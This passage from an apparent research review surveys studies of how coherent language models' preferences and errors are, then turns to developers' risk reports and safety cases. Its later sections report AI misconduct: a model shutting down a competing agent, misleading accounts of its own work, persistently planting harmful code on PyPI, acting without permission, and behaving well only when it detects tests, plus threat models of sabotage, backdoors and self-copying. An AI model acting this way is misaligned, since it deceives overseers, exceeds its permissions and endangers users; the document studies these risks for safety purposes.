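| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and the middle-sized model did best both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent these models are.

The test is strict, though, and it can give equally indifferent models very different results. A model that always answers "A" chooses the varied statement exactly half the time at every step, so it passes every sequence. A model that flips a fair coin for every answer would pass only about two sequences in a thousand, with 20 answers per step. Ajayi and colleagues turned off random sampling, which should remove most of this randomness when a model answers without reasoning, and they also used less strict measures of the trend. But the percentages in the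 table still partly reflect how each model answers when it is indifferent.

### One noisy ranking or several

The inconsistencies that remain might be noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. They gave the models four tasks with 50 items each: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. They asked about every pair repeatedly, with four wordings and in both orders.

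If each choice compares two fixed scores, with independent noise of the same kind added to each, the choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, A must beat C at least 70 per cent of the time. Chawla and colleagues fitted the closest model of this kind without assuming a shape for the noise, then simulated 1,000 data sets from it to see how large the violations could get by chance.

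The real violations were larger in nearly every case, and they remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. Their size varied greatly. The average shortfall beyond chance was typically 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. In one clear cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

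Chawla and colleagues take this to rule out any single ranking with independent noise, including the model from *Utility Engineering*. But that model lets the amount of noise differ between outcomes, and unequal noise can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose A has a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. A beats B 51 per cent of the time and B practically always beats C, but A beats C only 64 per cent of the time. Unequal noise still can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. The case against a single ranking therefore depends on such cycles, but the study's main statistic averages them with milder violations.

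Their alternative is that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose a traveller picks one of these three rankings at random before every choice:

- Memphis, New York, Chicago
- New York, Chicago, Memphis
- Chicago, Memphis, New York

Average answers can form a cycle even when no single ranking contains one. For example, Memphis could be chosen over New York, New York over Chicago, and Chicago over Memphis, each two times in three.

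Chawla and colleagues fitted a model with up to five rankings. It usually predicted choices on held-back pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, and the gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives. The effective number of rankings for the car dilemmas was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 2.57 for people and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The DeepSeek figure is doubtful because the fitted model allowed at most five rankings and the method worked less well on simulated data with five rankings.

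Some of these rankings look like moral outlooks. The one that accounted for 59 per cent of human choices favours children and pregnant women, and Gemma 4 31B had a similar one. Another, which accounted for 26 per cent of human choices, favours doctors and executives. Other rankings look like confusion about facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in population in two of its rankings, which accounted for 41 per cent of its choices, and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated across questions could produce similar patterns, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

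If they are right, an average utility function could mislead a safety team. A dangerous ranking that governed 5 per cent of a model's answers would barely change the average, but users would still encounter it.

### Two ways of asking for a price

The experiments described so far asked models to choose, but developers also ask models for numbers, such as an estimate of what a customer would pay. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such numbers are consistent with each other. The researchers gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. One asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other showed two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the two.

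Suppose a model says that a person would pay up to \$300 for one room and \$360 for another, and the listed prices are \$250 and \$280. The first room is worth \$50 more to the person than it costs, and the second is worth \$80 more. The price of the second could therefore rise by \$30 before the person became indifferent between the rooms, so the model should answer \$30 when asked directly for this amount. This assumes only that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price, and the items can have any value.

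Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 such questions 15 times and looked for the values that best fitted the average answers. They divided the questions into nine groups, three for each kind of item. They could reject the hypothesis that the answers fitted a consistent set of values in all nine groups for five of the models, and in four groups for Qwen 3.6 27B. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the listed prices for flights and apartments, but 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels.

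Qwen failed the fewest tests but had the largest error for hotels. Its answers probably varied more from one attempt to the next, which makes a consistent bias harder to detect. Counting failed tests can therefore make an erratic model look better than a steady one.

Most of the disagreement was between the two kinds of question. Depending on the model, the two kinds led to significantly different answers for 42 to 88 per cent of the pairs of offers. In 2 to 12.5 per cent of pairs, the difference reversed which offer the person was supposed to prefer, so a booking agent that used one kind of question would buy a different room from an agent that used the other.

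These judgements are about a described customer, so they don't show that the model has inconsistent values of its own. The assumption about prices may also fail if the customer has a fixed budget. People also give inconsistent prices when the wording changes. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so it isn't clear whether the models are less consistent than the customers they stand in for.

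### Consistent about returns, inconsistent about labels

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) used options with fewer details. They described investments by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and had twelve models reply with a single letter and no reasoning. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and at the standard sampling setting, the probability of choosing a token is proportional to the exponential of its score. Economists have used the same formula to model people's choices since the 1970s, but they have to estimate the scores, whereas Buchanan and Foster could read them directly for the seven open models.

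They gave each model an index for each of several axioms, with 1 meaning perfect compliance.

| What the model should do | Lowest index | Highest index |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer a higher return with lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Avoid cycles | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Treat two identical investments alike | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Ignore a third investment that is worse than both others | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Every model also scored 1.000 on an index of continuity wherever it could be computed, but this is weak evidence that the models' preferences are continuous. The test takes a series of investments that starts worse than some reference investment and ends better, and checks whether the model switches from preferring the reference to preferring the investments in the series. A model whose preferences jumped suddenly would pass too. Andrews notes that continuity axioms have no content when there are finitely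 many options, so no list of answers could have shown a violation.

The third row supports Mazeika and colleagues' interpretation of order effects. When the two investments were identical, most models picked one position almost every time, which costs an investor nothing. The last row matters more. Gemma 4 31B had an index of 0.122, which corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds of choosing one investment over another after the researchers added a third that nobody should want. This could raise a 75 per cent preference to 98 per cent or lower it to 17 per cent. Buchanan and Foster found that the order of preference stayed fairly stable but its strength did not, so the choice could change mainly when two options are almost equally preferred.

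Buchanan and Foster also estimated each model's risk aversion, β, using the utility μ − β(μ² + σ²), where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation. All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 for two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one investment returns 10 per cent on average with a standard deviation of 30, and another returns 7 per cent with a standard deviation of 10. With β = 0.003, their utilities are 7.0 and 6.6, so the model chooses the riskier one. With β = 0.011, they are −1.0 and 5.4, so it chooses the safer one. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards chosen values of β, and its choices closely matched the targets.

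### Whether the rankings affect behaviour

A ranking becomes a safety concern if the model acts on it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first repeated the *Utility Engineering* procedure on seven models, with outcomes about saving people of different religions and nationalities, saving animals and adopting policies. The models were highly coherent by this standard, as the fitted utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889 for any model and topic.

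The researchers then asked each model to write essays, summarize grant proposals, report on technical failures and translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three language models judged which text was better without seeing the prize.

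| Difference between the prompts | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked prize or low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best or not | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize or no prize | 40.5% |

The first figure comes from 8,400 pairs of texts. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so it is indistinguishable from chance and any average effect is probably small. Urging the model to do well improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models were able to write better and the judges were able to detect the improvement.

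Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. Prizes with higher utility, even saving 1,000 lives, didn't improve the work compared with a contest that named no prize, which is evidence against the explanation that the low-ranked prizes were attractive too. Larger differences in utility had no more effect than small ones. Letting the models reason before writing an essay made no difference either.

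The models may not have believed that a sponsor existed. However, they did worse work when the prize was harmful, so they did respond to some prizes. But the researchers chose those prizes as causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the worse work may be a learned reaction to harmful requests. The researchers also didn't test the latest frontier models or agents that work over many steps, which might act on a preference differently.

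The rankings do predict some behaviour, including models' answers to the open-ended questions in *Utility Engineering*. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A ranking seems to predict a model's other judgments about what is better, but not how hard it works. Omohundro's chess machine is dangerous because it works to bring about what it ranks highly, and coherent answers to a questionnaire don't show that a model does this.

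### How the same model can pass one test and fail another

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, partly because the experiments used different kinds of options. Two outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes kayaks and asteroids usually differ greatly in value, so even a crude ranking orders them correctly. Ordering pedestrians who differ only in age or profession, or versions of a statement that differ by one step, requires a much finer ranking.

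The form of the question also matters. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the same questions in seven languages, with spelling mistakes, with different labels and after long extracts of software code, and the utilities hardly changed. Ford and colleagues changed the kind of answer they asked for, from the price of one item to the difference between two, and found large disagreements between the answers. A ranking can therefore hold when a question is rephrased but fail when someone asks for the same information in another form, and an agent at work would meet both kinds of change.

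The third difference is whether anything depends on the answer. Only Zhou and Ackerman attached a consequence to a separate task, and theirs was the only experiment in which the utilities predicted nothing. A developer who wants to use a coherence score would need to test the model with the options, question format and stakes it will face in use.

Theory was most useful where it specified exactly what a hypothesis rules out. Chawla and colleagues used strong stochastic transitivity to test noisy rankings in general, without assuming a particular shape for the noise. Ford and colleagues derived their two ways of calculating the same number from the assumption of a single set of values. Andrews recommends another theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, that tests beliefs and utilities together. Suppose a model buys tickets that pay \$1 if it rains and others that pay \$1 if it stays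 dry. Rain tickets are more expensive relative to dry tickets on Monday than on Tuesday, yet the model buys more rain tickets and fewer dry tickets on Monday. No fixed belief about rain, combined with a utility function that never favours risk, can explain both days' purchases, and the theorem gives the complete list of such conflicts.

Passing that test would show that some combination of beliefs and utilities fits the choices, but not which one. Yamin, Tang and colleagues address this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* by asking a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then working out which utilities would make that decision the best one. This would distinguish the two coding agents that made identical choices for different reasons, if the probabilities a model states are the ones it acts on.

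Other findings did not come from any theorem. The axioms forbid a worthless third investment from changing the odds between two others, but they gave no reason to expect that models would break this rule so badly while almost never forming cycles, or that reasoning before answering would matter more than model size. The finding furthest from the theory is that offering models prizes they ranked highly did not improve their work. Decision theory defines a preference by what the agent chooses, and it treats writing a better essay to win a prize as one more choice. It has no separate category for an agent that ranks outcomes consistently when asked but makes no effort to bring about the ones it prefers.

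## Whether more capable models behave more coherently

The argument that advanced AI will behave like an expected utility maximizer relies on a forecast that training and competition will remove inconsistencies. The forum post *Agency and Coherence* quotes Yudkowsky's version, in which an agent trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples, losing one apple overall. Training that penalizes such losses makes the agent's decisions more consistent with each other, even if no part of the agent checks them all.

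According to the post, rivals should also push agents toward coherence. An agent on its own loses only when circumstances happen to expose an inconsistency, but coherent rivals would look for inconsistencies and exploit them. Developers mostly train each model without rivals, so the pressure on models should be gentler, according to the post.

### How strong the pressure is

Shah objects that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replies that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, if it makes some behaviours more likely than others. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for \$5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for \$7, and then accepts a \$1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays \$6 for a membership that is worse than the \$5 one. An observer could invent a goal that fits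 these purchases, but an assistant that actually wants its user to have a good membership and more money has a reason to change, and the change will affect what it buys next.

Grace lists three ways this pressure could act: an agent may make itself more coherent, its makers or the training process may favour coherence, or coherent agents may outcompete less coherent ones. Some developers already train for consistency directly. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes training that makes models behave the same way when prompts differ only in an irrelevant cue.

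An agent that became more coherent would probably keep goals close to its old ones. If it used to trade a red ball for anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on a fixed rate of twelve than to become Shah's twitching robot. It would then waste less and so pursue its goals more effectively.

Grace does not conclude that advanced AI will be coherent. According to AI Impacts, an agent will correct an inconsistency in its preferences only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough from it to make correcting it a priority, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. The pressure to become coherent may often be too weak to matter, and it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

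The strength matters because avoiding an inconsistency can use up more than it saves. Suppose an inconsistency makes an agent lose 1 per cent of the value at stake in one decision out of every 1,000. The overall loss is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 0.001 per cent. If the agent has to check every decision against earlier ones to avoid this loss, and the checks take 0.01 per cent of its output, that is ten times what they save.

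Such a loss is also very hard to detect in results. An agent that would otherwise succeed at 50 per cent of its tasks would succeed at 49.9995 per cent. Comparing the two versions would take about 20 billion runs of each before the difference equalled one standard error. Training that assigns credit to single decisions needs far fewer runs, but the agent still has to encounter the rare decision.

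A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* considers a race between an agent that never makes a mistake and one that makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps but takes 1 per cent less time over each step. If a single mistake loses the race, the faster agent wins a 68-step task with probability 0.99⁶⁸, or 0.505, and is more likely than not to lose any longer one. On this reasoning, the pressure towards consistency should be strongest in long tasks where a mistake can't be undone.

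### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Long tasks are where Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found the least consistent errors. They asked whether models that fail do so in the same way each time or differently on each attempt. Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of single attempts around that average:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

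The score for a set of questions is the total variance divided by the total error. A score of 0 means that all the error is systematic, and a score of 1 means that none of it is. Unlike coherence of preferences, this measure involves no trades or rankings, and it requires a known right answer to each question.

In the coding experiment, the right answer is for the code to pass every unit test (a small program that checks whether code works). Suppose the code passes one test in 24 of 30 attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.8, the squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Error-incoherence is then 0.16/(0.04 + 0.16) = 0.8. If the code passes in only 6 attempts, the variance is still 0.16, but the squared bias rises to 0.64 and error-incoherence falls to 0.2. For any single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate.

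Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, they used a logarithmic version of the split. Some of the safety questions were open-ended, with no defined right answer, so for these they measured only how much the answers varied in meaning.

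### Reasoning length, difficulty and model size

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions on every task. Models reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts of above-median length had clearly higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar. A larger reasoning budget lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller than the difference between longer and shorter attempts.

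Averaging several answers helped more. The researchers used 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged up to 32 at a time. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number averaged, as statistical theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. An agent that acts in the world usually can't average its attempts this way, because it can't undo one and make another.

The results for model size were less uniform. Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions into groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. On easy questions, larger models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, but the results were noisy. Bias fell with size at about the same rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions.

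When bias falls faster than variance, error-incoherence rises even though the model improves. Suppose a model's squared bias and variance are both 0.1, and a larger model's are 0.01 and 0.05. Total error falls from 0.2 to 0.06, while error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.83.

Variance's share of the error rose most clearly with size in small networks that the researchers trained themselves, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. The networks learned to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks did better overall, but bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

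However, these networks always chose the most likely next token, so the same starting point led to the same path. The variance must come from differences between starting points. In the language model experiments, it came from repeated attempts at one task, so the two results don't measure quite the same thing.

Hägele and colleagues also report a survey that one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, ran in 2023. Five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and organizations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that the first group considered more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent. But the second group was asked to judge coherence partly by how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour. By that standard, a thermostat is more coherent than Google because it has only one simple goal.

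### What kind of failure to expect

Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AI fails at long, difficult tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In the blog post accompanying *The Hot Mess of AI*, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They therefore recommend relatively more research on badly specified training goals and on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. These errors are consistent, and greater capability doesn't remove them. They did not study what causes error-incoherence, but they suggest that small errors build up over a long run unless corrected.

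RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that varying answers are not the same as incoherent goals. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias term of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of 0.999, yet it hardly ever errs and could be pursuing something harmful very competently. A broken model that always gives the same answer scores 0. Another commenter adds that the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player varies its moves, which would count as incoherence under this measure.

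RobertM also argues that the results on scale are mixed at best. In the Gemma 3 family, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell as model size increased on four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. RobertM says the abstract emphasizes the few rises, and that the blog post and its publicity went further.

The researchers accepted part of this criticism. One of them wrote in the comments on RobertM's post that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for a hasty blog post. The revised version describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent and the finding about long tasks as the most robust.

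Sohl-Dickstein still defended the paper's main inference that if a model's few remaining errors are mostly variance, any unintended goal it pursues is less likely to persist from one run to the next. Sohl-Dickstein also argued that AI companies work hard to reduce the total error but make no meaningful effort to change how it divides into bias and variance. If so, training favours coherence only where incoherence worsens performance on the task, as in Grace's account.

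Another commenter, David Johnston, argued that a skilled agent with the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, like the game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. Errors that are mostly variance are therefore evidence against that kind of agent, though Johnston considers this evidence extremely weak. The inference covers only failures that occur during tests. A model that behaves well in tests so that it can act differently later does not add to the measured bias, just as the reversed chess player made the right moves until someone upgraded its planner.

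*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* suggests that the finding about reasoning length may arise because a long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can. Answers would then vary more after long reasoning, no matter who was reasoning. A developer can still use the correlation to predict which jobs will fail erratically, but the correlation doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model less coherent.

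Models may also fail because they lose track of information. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes testing this by repeating the important facts just before the model decides. If the failures disappear, the model had the right values and abilities but had lost the information. The post reports no data, but the test would be easy to run.

### Other measures of the same answers

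In October 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues published the most damaging criticism of the results on scale, *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, in which they scored some invented sets of nine answers with the original code.

| Nine answers to a question with three options | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
| Four right, three for one wrong option and two for the other | 0.997 |
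| Three for each option | 0.940 |
| One right, eight for the same wrong option | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible incoherence score, higher than a model that answers evenly at random. This happens because the logarithmic version averages single-letter answers in a way that puts almost all the weight on the most common one. If that answer is right, the bias is zero and all the error counts as variance. Squared error gives scores close to the logarithmic ones for the top and bottom rows, 0.89 and 0.11, so changing the formula doesn't solve the problem.

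Over a set of questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions ten times. The weaker model always gives the same wrong answer to 40 questions and gets the other 60 right eight times in ten. It departs from its most common answer 120 times and is wrong 520 times, so its error-incoherence is 0.23. The stronger model always gives the same wrong answer to 5 questions and gets the other 95 right nine times in ten. It departs from its most common answer 95 times and is wrong 145 times, so its error-incoherence is 0.66, nearly three times as high, even though its answers are more consistent.

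Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on the hardest fifth of MMLU, and they fell on GPQA too. Error-incoherence, by contrast, rose for Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

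This does not make the original figures wrong, because a model whose only errors are occasional slips does fail unsystematically, which would matter to someone investigating an accident. But the figures do not show that larger models behave less coherently, and on these questions the larger models answered more consistently. The same artefact can't explain the finding about reasoning length, because accuracy generally fell as reasoning grew longer, and was similar for shorter and longer attempts at the same question.

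### Newer models

Graham and colleagues also tested 16 chat models, up to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, on 175 short questions. They chose questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could easily excuse a contradiction, such as whether someone who has had four beers may drive home. Each model answered each question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into groups so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from different groups. On average the models held the equivalent of 1.06 equally common positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions.

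The researchers designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, and they warn that a good score doesn't prove that a model is coherent. The questions also involve no tools or long tasks, so the test doesn't show whether newer models still fail erratically on long tasks.

Models fine-tuned on narrow data were much less coherent. GPT-4.1 gave the same account of itself all 20 times it was asked who it was. After training on code with hidden security flaws, it gave five incompatible accounts, and over all the questions it held the equivalent of about 2.4 positions. Its score in school mathematics also fell from 94 to 78 per cent, but most of the other fine-tuned models lost no mathematical ability and still contradicted themselves more. Training can therefore make a model less coherent without making it worse at school mathematics.

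Studies disagree about whether larger models have more coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer preference cycles in larger models, while Ajayi and colleagues found no link between size and how reliably 16 models responded to improvements in an option. Some models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make preferences more coherent. If so, comparing models by size alone cannot separate the effects of scale and training.

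### What a theorem would have to predict

A useful theorem about this pressure would state how fast each kind of inconsistency disappears under a given kind of training. A toy case gives an idea of its form. Suppose a situation makes up a fraction f of an agent's decisions, and the agent makes an inconsistent choice there with probability p, at a cost of c. A single adjustable score determines p by the standard logistic formula, and training changes that score in proportion to its effect on the average result. Then

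$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta f c\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where t is the amount of training and η is the learning rate. Reducing p from 50 to 10 per cent takes about 13/(ηfc), and reducing it to 1 per cent takes about 108/(ηfc), eight times as long. An inconsistency that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to reach the same level. If the consistent choice has a cost k of its own, c − k replaces c in the formula, and when k is larger than c, training makes the inconsistency more common.

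Training a real network on some situations also affects how it behaves in others. Training on common decisions may remove a rare inconsistency that resembles them, but training on one subject can also create inconsistencies in others, as it did in Graham and colleagues' fine-tuned models. A theorem about real systems would have to predict these side effects, which depend on how the network generalizes.

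No result covered so far predicts how quickly training reduces regret or which inconsistencies remain. The bounds derived from regret limit how an agent can behave only once its regret is known. Karwowski and Douglas's proof about repeated correction comes closest, but it covers only an agent's failure to anticipate its own later choices. Hägele and colleagues measured how fast bias and variance fall with model size, but nobody has derived those rates from a theory of training.

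Researchers could easily test such a theory on the fine-tuned models. Adding written reasoning to the training data made three of them more consistent, but not as consistent as ordinary chat models. Two others had learned politically slanted economics, and mixing in an equal amount of harmless data restored their original consistency. The theory would need to predict both results from the training data alone, which coherence theorems have not yet done.

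## Which results would change a safety decision, and whether they are within reach

None of the theorems and measures described so far meets all five of the engineer's requirements. The table shows where each one falls short.

| Result | Measurable premises | Stated error | Outcomes fixed in advance | Covers untested situations | Number for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | No | No | Yes, once someone lists them | Only new gambles on the same outcomes | No |
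| Thornley's theorem about Neutrality | Partly | No | Yes (shutdown times) | Only where the premises still hold | No |
| Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, approximate version | In small, fully visible worlds | Yes | Yes (final states) | No | A minimum regret |
| Afriat's index | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kotawala's residual | Yes, if someone lists the links | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for repairing forecasts |
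| World-model theorems | Partly | Yes | Yes (the tester sets the goal) | No | Error of the extracted model |
| Bellot and colleagues' bound | Partly | Yes | Yes, if the tester knows the goal | Yes | Yes, but it rules out nothing in wholly new situations |
| Error-incoherence | Yes, where right answers exist | Sampling error only | Yes | No | No |

Only Bellot and colleagues' bound has a yes in both of the last two columns, and it assumes a great deal about the agent's beliefs and goal. Error-incoherence is easy to measure, and some people have drawn policy conclusions from it. Kinne (2026) objects in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* that measuring it requires correct answers, which the open-ended settings where organizations use AI don't supply.

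### How developers decide now

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that only the company uses. It considers eight ways a model with access to an organization's systems could prepare the way for a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, hiding back doors in code or copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic separates known misalignment from two unknown kinds, one that affects a model's behaviour almost everywhere and one that appears only in particular contexts. In its argument, the risk from each kind is the product of roughly three factors: how likely the misalignment is to exist, how much harm it would do, and how likely the safeguards are to fail. The risk is therefore low if any one factor is low enough.

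For known misalignment, the first factor is high because Anthropic has seen examples, so the argument depends on the other two. For unknown misalignment that affects behaviour everywhere, Anthropic relies mainly on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist, since the company calls its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm.

Much of this depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's tests and monitors. A clean record is good evidence that a model is safe only if this claim is true, because a deceptive model with those capabilities could produce the same record. Anthropic lists this as a limitation, and adds that models may recognize tests more often than it believes and that their behaviour may change suddenly with scale.

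The alignment assessment in Anthropic's previous report, the February *Risk Report* (2026), includes the heading "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals". Between the two reports, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from very low to low. ITmedia (2026), a Japanese technology publisher, attributes the change to the models' behaviour in tests, in which Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent and gave misleading impressions of its own work.

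METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed two parts of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to their alignment training or the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as fairly lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

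Part of Anthropic's case is that current models can't yet do everything that causing a catastrophe would require. This argument no longer holds once capabilities grow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on extensive non-public data from the company, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

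OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are arguments from evidence that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by staff and public release), with a safety review before each move to the next. During research, OpenAI keeps its frontier models off the live internet and relies heavily on monitoring and sandboxes (isolated computing environments) because it can't yet fully rely on the models' alignment. Alignment matters more once people start using a model for practical work.

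Behavioural tests have already changed at least one major decision. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI didn't need a theorem to make this decision because the tests revealed the misbehaviour.

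In another case, the tests missed the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways once a limited number of staff began using it. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

Tests are also less informative if the model detects signs that it is being tested, because those signs may be the only reason it behaves well.

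A model can also be wrong about this, or say something that doesn't match its actions. In an assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 persistently tried to plant harmful code on PyPI, the main public source of Python software packages. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, although it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet and acted as if it knew this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model still took offensive actions.

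### Where a theorem could enter

Developers can test some parts of these arguments directly, such as whether a model can write an attack program. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its sandboxes. The weak step is inferring from a model's behavior in tests how it will behave when much more is at stake.

Suppose a developer expects a model to have 100,000 opportunities in a year to cause a catastrophe. The developer's safeguards would stop 99 attempts in 100, and the developer will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that year. The model may then misbehave on at most 1 opportunity in a million, because 100,000 × 0.000001 × 0.01 = 0.001. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 million tests without a failure, and the model would also have to behave the same way on real opportunities as it did in the tests.

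A theorem could support the claim in Anthropic's argument that unknown, context-dependent misalignment would do little harm. At OpenAI, it could inform the safety review before staff begin using a model, when the company starts to rely more on alignment and less on isolation. Each of the four results below would provide a number for such decisions.

### Carrying test results over to real work

The most valuable result would limit how often a model misbehaves in untested, high-stakes situations, given its choices in tests. One such limit is easy to prove. Consider everything inside the model that affects its next action, including the text it has written so far. Let τ be the largest difference between the probability that any given feature of this state appears in tests and the probability that it appears in real work. Since the state determines how likely each action is,

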